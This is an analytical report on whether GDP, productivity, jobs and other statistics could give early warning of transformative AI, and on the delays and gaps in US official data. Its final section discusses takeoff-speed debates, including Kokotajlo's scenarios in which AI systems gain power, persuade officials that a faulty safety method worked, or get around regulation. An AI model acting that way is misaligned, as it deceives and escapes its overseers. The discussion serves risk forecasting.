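| Signs that statistics miss productivity gains | No broad acceleration outside the computer industry | Negative |

The last test checks whether statisticians underestimated how much computers had improved. If they did, an airline that bought better computers would seem to be producing more from the same inputs, so measured TFP would rise in airlines and other industries that use computers heavily. Nordhaus found no such general pattern.

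In the simulation, growth passes 20% at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. Nordhaus extended the trend since 2000 and calculated that the share would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and expected plenty of warning if it ever came.

Consumer spending was another reason for doubt. Between 1929 and 2012, Americans tended to spend a slightly smaller share of their money on things whose prices fell fastest. Industries that improve quickly therefore become a smaller part of the economy, which reduces growth, but only by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

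Extending old trends works only if AI replaces labour about as gradually as earlier machines did. AI that could do almost any office job would raise the elasticity itself, which we could not learn in advance from past estimates. The model also assumes that its technology improves at a fixed 10% a year, which leaves out the feedback loop in AI research. In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson noted that many other models of a singularity are possible, but challenged others to find a simple one that fits the data better. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that a slow transition was not well advanced by 2015, but much weaker evidence about whether a fast one could start later.

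### Stanford's twelve indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has turned Nordhaus's idea into a regularly updated Transformation Tracker, which follows 12 US indicators. It kept the tests for productivity growth, the capital share and information capital, and dropped the other three:

- Reliable, up-to-date estimates of the elasticity are too hard to produce.
- The ratio of capital to output could move either way. Companies might build a lot of machines before output rises much, but each machine should eventually produce far more, which would lower the ratio.
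- Nobody regularly publishes estimates of the productivity gains that official statistics miss, though the lab hopes to add its own.

It added output growth, labour productivity, real interest rates, energy use and the network-adjusted capital share. This last measure is the share of a product's price that goes to the owners of capital across the whole supply chain. Suppose a server costs $1,000. The assembler pays $200 in wages, keeps $100 for its owners and spends $700 on parts. If the parts makers pay $300 in wages and keep $400, the network-adjusted share is ($100 + $400) ÷ $1,000, or 50%. In electronics, a share near 100% would mean that machines were making more machines with hardly any human labour.

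These were the ratings on 1 July 2026:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; computing and other information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; TFP growth; labour productivity growth; network-adjusted capital share in electronics; the highest such share in any industry; total energy consumption |

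No indicator counted as evidence against a transformation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that seven had been neutral, three mild and two strong in May, so the overall picture had changed only slightly.

### Why "strong evidence" isn't decisive

To rate an indicator, the lab first fits a straight-line trend to its history up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The fit allows for the fact that one unusually high reading tends to follow another. The lab then simulates the years after 2019 as if the indicator had stayed around the level its trend had reached in 2010, with only the usual ups and downs. It compares the average of the past year's data with these simulations. A result higher than 95% of them is strong evidence, and a result higher than 80% to 95% of them is mild evidence. A result in the bottom 20% is contradictory evidence.

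The lab compares today's figures with their 2010 level, not with where the existing trend would have taken them. An indicator that had risen steadily by 0.3 percentage points a year since 1997 would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level by 2026. The lab might call that strong evidence, even though the trend began long before ChatGPT and never changed. The lab chose this method deliberately, because it counts a persistent trend as evidence. It also wanted indicators that had been falling to regain the lost ground before they counted.

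Both indicators rated strong are of this kind. The lab's notes describe each as continuing its historical upward trend, not speeding up. Nordhaus had already found a rising capital share and a shift towards information capital, and still thought the singularity was about a century away.

The capital share can also rise for other reasons. Nordhaus's version includes everything that isn't pay for labour, such as mineral royalties and, when measured for the whole economy, the value of living in a home one owns. Some economists think housing and measurement problems explain much of the increase. A rising share is likely whether or not a crunch is coming, so it should change the estimated odds of one very little. A sudden jump would be more informative, especially if productivity jumped too.

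Six of the 12 indicators were rated mild or strong, compared with about 2.4 (20%) expected by chance if nothing had changed and the indicators were independent. Relying on this count would be misleading because the method favours indicators with long-standing upward trends, and three of the six measure the economy's shift towards software and computers. The measures of output and productivity growth, which would show a transformation most directly, were all rated neutral.

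Averaging over a year makes the ratings steadier but slower to change. If annual growth jumped from 2% to 10%, the average would be 4% after one quarter and would take a year to reach 10%. Real interest rates have risen since July, so that indicator may now be closer to a strong rating, though AI is only one possible reason for the rise.

### Electricity

Electricity use helps check the computing data, because data centres can't run without power. The lab found that US electricity generation was growing slightly faster than its historical average rate, but total energy consumption was not. Generation is the electricity that power stations produce, so a new plant counts only when it runs.

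National totals reveal only large changes, though. The United States generates roughly 500 GW on average, and the computers at Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, would use only about 0.25% of that at full power. Companies would need about 10 GW of new data centres running around the clock to add 2% to national generation. An increase that large would stand out, because US generation barely grew in the 2010s, but it is many times the size of any single site that might matter.

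Hot summers, new factories and electric cars also increase electricity demand. Computing power at the largest data centres has been growing faster than their electricity use. A surge in electricity use would help confirm that companies were running many more chips, but an AI transition that depended on better algorithms might not cause one.

### The Federal Reserve's three groups

While the Stanford lab looks for explosive growth, Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve try to track the earlier stages too. They sort public data into three groups:

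- **Capabilities and costs:** METR's time horizons, the cost of AI chips, and South Korean export prices for memory chips. Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the most common kind of computer memory.
- **Investment and adoption:** capital spending, data centre construction, US chip production, and a Census Bureau survey that asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI.
- **Productivity and labour:** productivity by industry, unemployment and participation by age, layoffs and job openings.

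In July 2026, the first two groups were changing rapidly and the third mostly wasn't, so Soto and colleagues said the economy was in a buildout phase.

They also compared industries by their exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries (information, finance, and professional and business services) than in industries such as construction and hospitality, but the trends in each group have been fairly steady. A lead that existed before AI can't be evidence of AI's effects. It would be more suggestive if the lead widened, although these industries could also pull ahead for other reasons.

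Experiments usually find that AI helps people work faster, but industry figures show little gain, partly because most experiments measure tasks rather than whole jobs. If a programmer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI cuts that time by 10%, it saves 3% of the week. The firm may gain even less if the finished code has to wait for review.

### How AI can raise GDP without raising productivity

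Economists calculate gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Building a data centre adds to GDP even if its computers never do anything useful. Productivity needn't change, because the builders also work more hours. If the computers help other firms produce more, that gain is separate and usually comes later.

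Imports matter because GDP counts only what a country makes itself. If a company spends $10 billion on servers, including $7 billion on imported parts, investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $7 billion, so GDP rises by only $3 billion. Subtracting imports removes what other countries made and doesn't mean that imports make the country poorer.

Soto and colleagues estimate each category's contribution to growth roughly like this:

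contribution = category's share of GDP × its annualised growth rate

If software made up 2% of GDP and grew 30%, it would add 0.6 percentage points to GDP growth. The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so one estimate of AI's contribution to growth includes all spending on software, computers, data centres and power facilities, some of it unrelated to AI. It then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. The accounts don't show what share of those imports is for investment, so the estimate bases that share on imports of capital goods and consumer goods in general.

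By this method, AI-related spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the economy's 2.1% annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Without the 0.45 points subtracted for net imports of computers and parts, the contribution would have been about 1.2 points.

Other estimates vary widely. The bank ING calculates that investment in computers and software accounted for 44% of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, or 36% after subtracting net imports. But according to Gizmodo, Goldman Sachs' chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said AI investment contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025 because so much of it adds to the GDP of Taiwan and South Korea instead. The estimates cover different periods, and imports can surge in one quarter and fall back in the next. Counting all software as AI also raises both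 of ING's figures.

Even an accurate figure would give little warning of a crunch beyond what the capital spending data already provide, because it measures the same investment after a longer delay. The figure would also rise in a bubble.

### Is AI already raising productivity?

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Growth over the whole year was only 2.1%, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* shows, so the quarterly rate may not indicate an acceleration. An annual rate of 3.6% means growth of about 0.9% in one quarter, so productivity must have grown by only about 1.2% in the previous three quarters combined.

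In early 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that productivity had grown by an average of 2.2% a year over the current business cycle, which began in late 2019. Growth over the past year was therefore ordinary by recent standards. Productivity has still grown faster than the roughly 1.5% a year of the previous cycle, and economists disagree about whether AI has contributed to the faster growth.

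Most officials and researchers who have looked at this think AI has contributed little so far. The presidents of the Boston and Richmond Federal Reserve banks said in February 2026 that AI wasn't yet driving the surge, though both thought it could later, according to the Boston Fed's *Fed presidents* (2026). A St. Louis Fed analysis of nearly 490,000 company earnings calls also suggests the gains have yet to arrive, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Fed study*. Past technologies were similarly slow to raise productivity.

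Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, doubts that there has been any lasting improvement. A San Francisco Fed measure of TFP, which removes the effect of firms working their existing staff and equipment harder, grew by only 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two figures measure different things. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills,

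growth in labour productivity ≈ TFP growth + capital's share × growth in capital per hour

If capital's share of income is 40% and firms give their workers 3% more equipment, labour productivity rises by 1.2% even if TFP doesn't change. Economists call this capital deepening, and some of the difference between Luck's two figures must come from it. The gain can be lasting, and the capital may include spending on AI. But the TFP figure counts against the idea that firms have suddenly become much better at using what they have.

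The Gulf Times reports that other economists think the pickup in productivity is an early effect of AI. The St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* cites research by the bank's own economists, who found that productivity had risen in occupations where AI use became more common. This finding is more relevant than the national total, but people may adopt AI fastest in occupations where productivity was already rising.

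Economists interviewed for Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) explained the recent strong productivity growth without mentioning AI. They said output had grown well while weak hiring and a slow-growing labour force held down hours. This comes close to restating the definition of productivity, since it doesn't explain how firms produced more without many more hours of work. AI, better equipment or busier staff could each be part of the explanation.

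Some claimed benefits of AI are too large to fit the national figures if they apply widely. Fortune (2026) describes a London School of Economics study in which AI potentially saved people in certain professions a workday a week. If one worker in ten finished five days' work in four and spent the fifth day producing more, national productivity would rise by about 2.5%, more than it grew last year. AI may well have added a few tenths of a percentage point, but either savings that large are still rare or most of the time saved isn't turning into measured output.

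## Delays and gaps in official statistics

When the US government revised its GDP figures in September 2026, it still didn't have the business tax returns for 2024. Official statistics are usually more reliable than estimates from companies and outside analysts, but they take a long time to finalize, and most of their categories predate modern AI.

### From a capability to a settled figure

Reliable figures on the effects of a new AI capability arrive late because it takes time for employers to start using it, for their use to change something that statisticians measure, and for statisticians to collect, publish and correct the figures.

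Suppose a model that can settle routine insurance claims is released in January 2027. An insurer spends six months testing it and connecting it to its records, then stops replacing claims staff who leave. After another six months, the fall in staff is large enough to notice. If the final count of jobs takes a further 11 months, it arrives in December 2028, 23 months after the model's release. Over that time, METR's time horizon would grow about 84-fold if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold if it doubled every seven.

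Statistical agencies can shorten only the time it takes to measure a change after it happens. If an insurer took three years to trust an AI model enough to use it, even statistics published instantly would show no effect on its business during those years.

### When US figures arrive

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles US GDP, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles figures on jobs and productivity. This is their usual timetable, based on BEA (2026) and the planned dates in BLS's *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations*:

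| Statistic | First figure | Later corrections |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 30 days after the quarter | after 60 and 90 days, every autumn, and about every five years |
| Payroll jobs | within about ten days of the month's end | in the next two months, then once a year against tax records |
| Labour productivity | about five weeks after the quarter | after about ten weeks, then when GDP or hours change |
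| Jobs and wages by county, from tax records | about five months after the quarter | |

From 2000 to 2024, estimates of annualised GDP growth changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points between about 30 and 90 days after the quarter ended. BEA (2016) put the average change from the first estimate to the latest five-yearly revision at 1.2 points.

Estimates for a single quarter can change more. In February 2026, BEA (2026) estimated that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 1.4% in the last quarter of 2025. It then cut the estimate to 0.7%, as Quartz reported, and later to 0.5% (BEA, 2026). BEA revised growth in the third quarter of 2026 up from 3.4% to 4.3% in about a month (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). That revision of 0.9 points, mainly to investment and consumer spending, is larger than the 0.73 points that AI-related spending contributed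 to growth in the first quarter. Anyone using a first GDP estimate to judge whether the AI boom was speeding up could easily get the wrong answer.

Revisions of this size couldn't hide explosive growth, though. If annualised growth jumped to 20% on 1 January, the first estimate would show it at the end of April, and the time horizon would have roughly doubled by then. The revisions mostly obscure smaller changes that might come earlier and give more warning.

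Some of the best data take years to arrive. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced that the September update would open estimates for every quarter since the start of 2021 to revision, using business tax returns from 2023 because those from 2024 would not be available. Figures for particular industries can be slow too. The British government planned to wait until January or February 2026 to publish its first, provisional figures for the digital sector's 2024 output, according to its announcement *Economic Estimates*.

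### Jobs that were never there

BLS estimates payroll jobs each month from a survey of employers. Once a year it checks the March total against unemployment insurance records, which nearly all employers have to file. BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026), published on 11 February, lowered the March 2025 total by 862,000 jobs, or 0.5%. The average correction over the previous ten years was 0.2%.

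The final correction came 11 months after the month it described. At the current rate, the time horizon doubles about three times in 11 months, so it grows about eightfold:

2^(11 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 8.3

At the older rate it would triple. Some of the overcounted jobs may have been in the published totals for even longer, because the error had been building since the check for March 2024.

In September 2025, BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated that the job count for March 2025, six months earlier, would be corrected down by 911,000, which was fairly close to the final number. But BLS doesn't change the official series until the final correction. When it did, the official figure for job growth in 2025 fell from 584,000 to 181,000, Reuters reported.

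A news report carried by 93.5 The Lloyd, a radio station, attributes the large corrections since the pandemic to low survey response rates and problems with BLS's statistical model. Nothing suggests that AI caused the error, but an error this large could hide AI's effects. The fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI would remove at most about 0.6% of US jobs if it applied nationally, and the monthly total could fail to show a loss of that size for most of a year.

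Errors for single industries can be larger and run in the opposite direction. In BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), the preliminary correction for March 2026 lowers total employment by 79,000 but raises employment in the information industry by 87,000, or 3%. This industry includes software publishers, so it is one of the first places people look for jobs lost to AI. If the final correction in February 2027 confirms the estimate, the monthly figures will have understated the industry's employment.

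### A month without an unemployment rate

The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress had not approved its funding. Interviewers for the monthly household survey, which produces the unemployment rate, stopped work and did not collect October's answers later, so there will never be an official US unemployment rate for that month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had never skipped a monthly employment report before, according to Bloomberg Government's *BLS Cancels October Jobs Report After Missed Data in Shutdown* (2025). BLS could still collect October's payroll figures from employers and published them with November's.

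The effects lasted beyond October. According to BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*, only 64% of households responded in November, the lowest rate on record. The unemployment rate had to change by 0.26 percentage points to be statistically significant, up from 0.21 in September. BLS couldn't produce household survey estimates for the fourth quarter, and researchers have no individual records for October. Crane and Soto's study of programmers uses the same survey, so anyone extending the study will have to work around the missing month.

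BLS published third-quarter productivity figures on 8 January instead of 6 November, and BEA replaced its first two GDP estimates for that quarter with a single estimate, according to Fox Business' *US economy grew much faster than expected in the third quarter*. BEA also had to estimate some of October's prices to calculate fourth-quarter GDP.

A political crisis could also stop official data collection during a short AI upheaval, but satellites would still photograph data centres and bond prices would still change every day.

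### What the categories miss

The accounts behind US GDP have no category for AI. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, of the Bureau of Economic Analysis, note in *Measuring AI's Direct Contribution to US GDP* that the bureau's detailed tables separate three kinds of circular saw blade for woodworking but mix AI chips, software and research in with other products. Even spending on AI research, which might indicate progress in AI, is poorly covered. A National Science Foundation survey first asked companies about it in 2019, and 2,590 reported some, but later surveys have not asked consistently. Highfill and colleagues warn that adding new questions to government surveys would take many years.

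Without a category for AI in official statistics, researchers have to infer its effects, and the results depend on their assumptions. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* found, using its main model, that AI raised productivity and reduced the inputs industries needed. The evidence was weaker under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

Much of AI's output is also hard to see in GDP because it goes into other products. Suppose a household pays a law firm $1,000 for a contract, and the firm pays an AI company $50 for help drafting it. GDP counts the $1,000 once, as $950 from the law firm and $50 from the AI company. If AI makes the contract better but the price stays the same, GDP doesn't change. If the firm charges by the hour and finishes in half the time, the household pays about half as much, and GDP may fall even though the household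 has the same contract.

Whether it falls depends on the price index, since statisticians often calculate the output of services like this:

real output = revenue ÷ price index

An accurate index would show that the price of a contract had halved, so real output would stay the same. An index of lawyers' hourly rates would not show this drop. BEA already stopped using one price index for legal services in its 2026 update because the index's recent movements were erratic and didn't fit other data.

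The price of AI itself is even harder to measure. If the cost of a fixed standard of AI work falls 13-fold in a year, as it has on some benchmarks, customers who spend the same total get 13 times as much work. But if the price index falls only 5%, measured output rises by about 5%. BEA's new price index for consumer software combines the prices of software, video games and web hosting, none of which tracks the cost of a fixed standard of AI work. Even a perfect index wouldn't necessarily give a better warning of a crunch, because it would already have shown AI output growing at extraordinary rates for years.

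National accounts leave out free services. Brookings points out that many people use AI without a subscription, or as an addition to office software whose price hasn't changed. The time they save raises measured output only if they use it to produce something that someone buys. The statistics could therefore miss large benefits to users, though a transition that greatly increased the supply of houses, medicines or machines would still raise GDP.

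### The productivity J-curve

New technology often requires employers to retrain people, rewrite software and redesign jobs. This work is an investment, because it costs money now and pays off later, but national accounts record little of it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how this omission can make productivity look lower or higher than it is.

Imagine a firm with 100 workers who each make one product a day. For two years, ten of them reorganise the firm's work around AI. The last column counts their work as output, valued at what they could have made instead:

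| Year | Workers making products | Products per worker making them | Recorded output | Output including reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 1.00 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 1.05 | 94.5 | 105 |
| 3 | 100 | 1.10 | 110 | 110 |

The firm employs 100 people throughout, so its recorded productivity falls 10% in the first year and jumps 16% in the third. With the reorganisation included, productivity doesn't fall, and it rises by only about 5% in the third year. On a graph, the recorded figures roughly form the letter J. Estimates of total factor productivity in the third year also overstate the firm's efficiency, because they count the benefits of the reorganisation but not its cost.

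Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if intangible investments related to computers and software were counted. If that gap had built up evenly over 20 years, official figures would have understated annual productivity growth by about 0.7 percentage points. That would be a serious error, but small compared with the growth transformative AI would bring.

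Electricity is the classic precedent. Many factories first used it to replace a central steam engine with one large electric motor driving the same shafts and belts. The bigger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit the work. US manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. Similarly, computers spread through offices in the 1970s and 1980s, but US productivity growth accelerated only in the second half of the 1990s, when it nearly doubled to 2.5% a year, as the economist Diane Coyle recalls in Arab News' *A world of abundance?*.

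The J-curve makes it easy to explain away disappointing data. If productivity growth is weak while companies spend heavily on AI, they could be in the curve's initial dip, or AI might not be very useful to them. The national figures would look much the same in either case. A better test would be whether the firms that reorganised earliest pull ahead of similar firms that started later.

The dip might also be shorter this time, because AI agents may be able to do some of the retraining, software work and planning themselves, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory.

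### Faster sources

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a representative sample of US firms whether they have recently used AI. Just over 21% said yes in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a BEA paper. The survey also asks whether firms expect to use AI within six months, which could make it a leading indicator of adoption. In 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Their prediction at the end of 2025 was just over 20%, much closer to the actual share. One accurate prediction is weak evidence that the survey can forecast adoption, particularly if adoption was rising steadily and so was easy to predict.

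A yes-or-no survey question about AI use doesn't show how much work AI is doing. A firm that uses a chatbot for the occasional letter and a firm that has automated half its office both count as users. If existing users handed most of their work to AI, the reported share of firms using it wouldn't change. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that adoption is growing rapidly, but that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

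Adoption figures also depend on whom a survey counts. About 35% of British firms with at least ten employees use AI, up from 12% in 2023, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026). That seems well above the American figure of 21%, but the US survey includes many very small firms. America leads in research on workers cited by Britain's Office for National Statistics, in which 43% of American workers and about 36% of British workers used AI for their jobs. Changes over time within one survey are therefore much more informative than comparisons between surveys.

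Private payroll records such as ADP's are almost as timely and far more detailed, and a government shutdown doesn't interrupt them. But ADP's customers may not represent the country, and the main study based on its records leaves out start-ups founded since 2021 because it follows a fixed set of employers. Those start-ups may be the firms most likely to use AI instead of hiring junior workers. Outside researchers also need ADP's permission to see the records.

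AI companies have the fastest data because they can see what people ask their models to do. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to job tasks. According to Soto and colleagues, it shows that use is concentrated in software development, technical writing and analysis. These conversations are much closer to actual work than survey answers are, and they could reveal a shift from AI helping workers to AI replacing them before any payroll changed.

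The index covers only one company's users, though, and Claude is especially popular with programmers. Growth in Claude's use for legal work, for example, could mean that lawyers were using more AI or that they had switched from ChatGPT. The index also doesn't show whether Claude's answers were good. Anthropic decides what to measure and publish, and it has a commercial interest in how useful and disruptive its product appears. Its usage data would be most valuable if several companies published comparable figures that an independent body could check.

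### Efforts to collect better data

In March 2025, New York State began asking employers whether automation contributed to mass layoffs. The White House's AI Action Plan, released that July, called on US agencies to study AI's effect on jobs using data they already collected. In November, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed making large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Employers' reports would arrive sooner than most research, but they depend on employers' own explanations for layoffs.

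BEA is trying to measure how much the production of AI adds to the US economy. Its director, Vipin Arora, promised experimental statistics during 2026, covering data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use (Arora (2026)). In late November, BEA still listed them among its planned statistics. Searches for "artificial intelligence" may miss them, because in September President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace that term with "super intelligence".

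Britain is at an earlier stage. The ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, sets out a plan for a separate AI account and identifies the product categories the agency would use. The agency has not yet solved several basic problems, including how to treat AI used in one country but owned by a company in another.

These accounts would give governments a much better idea of how large the AI industry is. They would be less useful as a warning, because they measure AI's production more than what it does for the firms that use it, and much of their data comes from the same slow surveys and company reports. Coyle and Poquiz recommend collecting more data on tasks and outcomes instead. That would come closer to detecting a general substitute for labour but would require new surveys.

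International rules are changing even more slowly. The 2008 standard that Britain still uses for its national accounts doesn't mention AI. The 2025 revision treats AI as a distinct asset, but countries generally aim to adopt it around 2029 or 2030. Some forecasters expect AI to be able to take over AI research two or three years before then.

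## Whether AI could accelerate inside laboratories before outside data show it

AI could become dangerous while the economy still looked normal, so delays in economic statistics matter more than they would if the economy changed for years first. A company could also speed up its research using chips it already had, in which case counts of chips and data centres would show nothing unusual either.

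### Why the economy might change first

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of a "slow takeoff" that outsiders could check. According to the research group AI Impacts, the definition requires world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% today. The four years must end before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which output doubled would also fall within a four-year period in which it at least doubled.

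A slow takeoff in this sense would still be extraordinarily fast, but official statistics could track it as it happened, because 19% growth would show even in the first GDP estimates.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff mainly because developers try to make AI useful. Before anyone builds a system that could double output in a year, someone should have built a slightly worse one, which should already be able to raise growth to perhaps 50%. He thought the gap between the two would probably be years rather than months.

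People who expect a sudden jump often point to human evolution, where fairly small changes to an ape's brain eventually let humans build spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, so that ability could jump as a side effect of other changes. He argued that AI companies work directly on making AI useful, so its usefulness should improve more smoothly.

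Even smooth progress could look sudden in GDP, though. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. While the AI part is small, it can grow very quickly without much effect on the total. Suppose, for illustration, that it starts at 0.5% of output and triples every year, while everything else grows 2%:

| Year | AI-driven share of output | Growth in total output |
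|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 11% | 10% |
| 4 | 27% | 24% |
| 5 | 53% | 56% |
| 6 | 76% | 106% |

In the first two years, this could look like an ordinary boom. The example only just satisfies Christiano's definition. If the AI part grew more than about 3.1-fold a year, output would double within one year before it had doubled over four. If it grew tenfold a year, total growth would rise from about 6% to 44% to nearly 300% in successive years. Anthropic's revenue has grown 12-fold in a year, although one company's revenue is a poor measure of everything AI adds to output.

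### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020) argued that the date to worry about is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come long before any visible disaster, for example when a company deploys a system it can't control.

Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from more capable AI, but they might require different capabilities, and each would have its own delay. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why both the capabilities and the delays should match. Kokotajlo accepts that growth could speed up first, and argues that uncertainty about the order is a reason not to rely on GDP.

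Much of the essay describes ways in which the point of no return could come first. Some involve AI systems that gain power for themselves:

- **Skills.** Succeeding in politics or war might require fewer abilities than speeding up a whole economy.
- **Cost.** AI has to be cheaper than workers before it can replace millions of them, but a political faction might gladly pay $1 million a day for one brilliant adviser.
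- **Speed.** New products need testing, factories and customers, which can take years. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two.
- **Weak opposition.** An AI system might only need to persuade officials that a faulty safety method had worked, which would be easier if many respected people already believed it.

In other cases, people cause most of the harm. A company or government that dismissed the risks of AI could use AI to win the argument about them, or AI persuasion tools could ruin public debate. Rival powers could keep their best AI to themselves, limiting its effect on economic growth. Kokotajlo also suggests that causing a catastrophe may be easier than accelerating the economy, since dozens of actors can already cause a catastrophe but none can accelerate the economy. And if research tools improved fast enough, a company could build several better generations of AI before the first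 had changed the economy. A later version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, adds AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that regulation could hold back AI's economic effects until AI was powerful enough to get around the rules.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be following its ancient trend. In the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one reader objected that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population had been growing at about 0.14% a year, which doubles a population in 500 years. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, but common estimates are nearer 50-fold. Kokotajlo conceded that the example gave less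 support than he had claimed.

Another objection is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to cause a disaster, so some economic acceleration should come first. Kokotajlo replies that accelerating growth might require automating about 30% of human tasks, and that AI that could do that many could probably also do at least one of the dangerous ones. He and Christiano discussed the essay, but Christiano wasn't convinced. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano expects AI products to take much less time to develop than past products, so companies could deploy one widely in the months or years before a much better version appeared.

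Kokotajlo is right that GDP could stay normal until it is too late. It is much less clear whether this is likely, because listing possible routes to that outcome doesn't show how probable any of them is. Christiano's point about quick deployment also looks stronger now that AI companies' revenue can grow several-fold in a year. But that growth has barely affected the total economy, which is closer to what Kokotajlo expected.

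Economic measures other than GDP could also give warning. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the point of no return comes before growth accelerates but after profitable AI products have alarmed everyone. Kokotajlo suggested that the market value of leading AI projects would be a much better measure than GDP. But in the late 2026 sell-off, AI shares fell while AI progress sped up, which is a reason to prefer revenue to market value.

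Revenue data could also fail to show an acceleration. In another scenario, a government and a technology company build a human-level AI system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, or about $88 million a year for one copy running continuously. That is far too expensive to replace most workers, but a government could run 100 copies for less than $9 billion a year, and neither job figures nor sales would reveal them.

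### How research could speed up on the same chips

A company wouldn't need new chips to create an enormous automated research staff. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day:

10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 20 million researchers

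The estimate allows for a tenfold error in either direction and assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers would cost no more to run than today's models.

The next question is whether such a workforce could keep making itself more productive. The usual model is:

growth in A per unit of time = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the company's software and E is research effort. β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of automated researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises over time only if λ is greater than β.

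The ratio λ ÷ β is r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of research effort eventually more than doubles software efficiency. That gain then supplies more than enough new effort for the next doubling.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. They start from a recent estimate that efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. The table compares this with a steady case and with one in which r is 0.7 (λ = 0.7 and β = 1), where each doubling takes 23% longer than the last:

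| Total gain in efficiency | Months if r is about 1.4 | Months if r is 1 | Months if r is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 times | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| 32 times | 14 | 23 | 36 |
| 512 times | 17 | 41 | 107 |

The accelerating case would be hard to recognise at first. Efficiency would improve about 13-fold in the first year, compared with roughly sixfold at today's pace. Outside estimates of algorithmic progress already differ by a factor of two and depend on guesses about training compute, so outside observers could easily miss the difference. Efficiency would improve about another 25-fold in the next five months.

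The estimates of r don't settle which column is right. The 90% intervals for the three research areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one lies entirely above 1. The estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. On the other hand, the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after pretraining. They also treat better AI researchers as equivalent to more of them, although a huge number of mediocre researchers might never match one genius.

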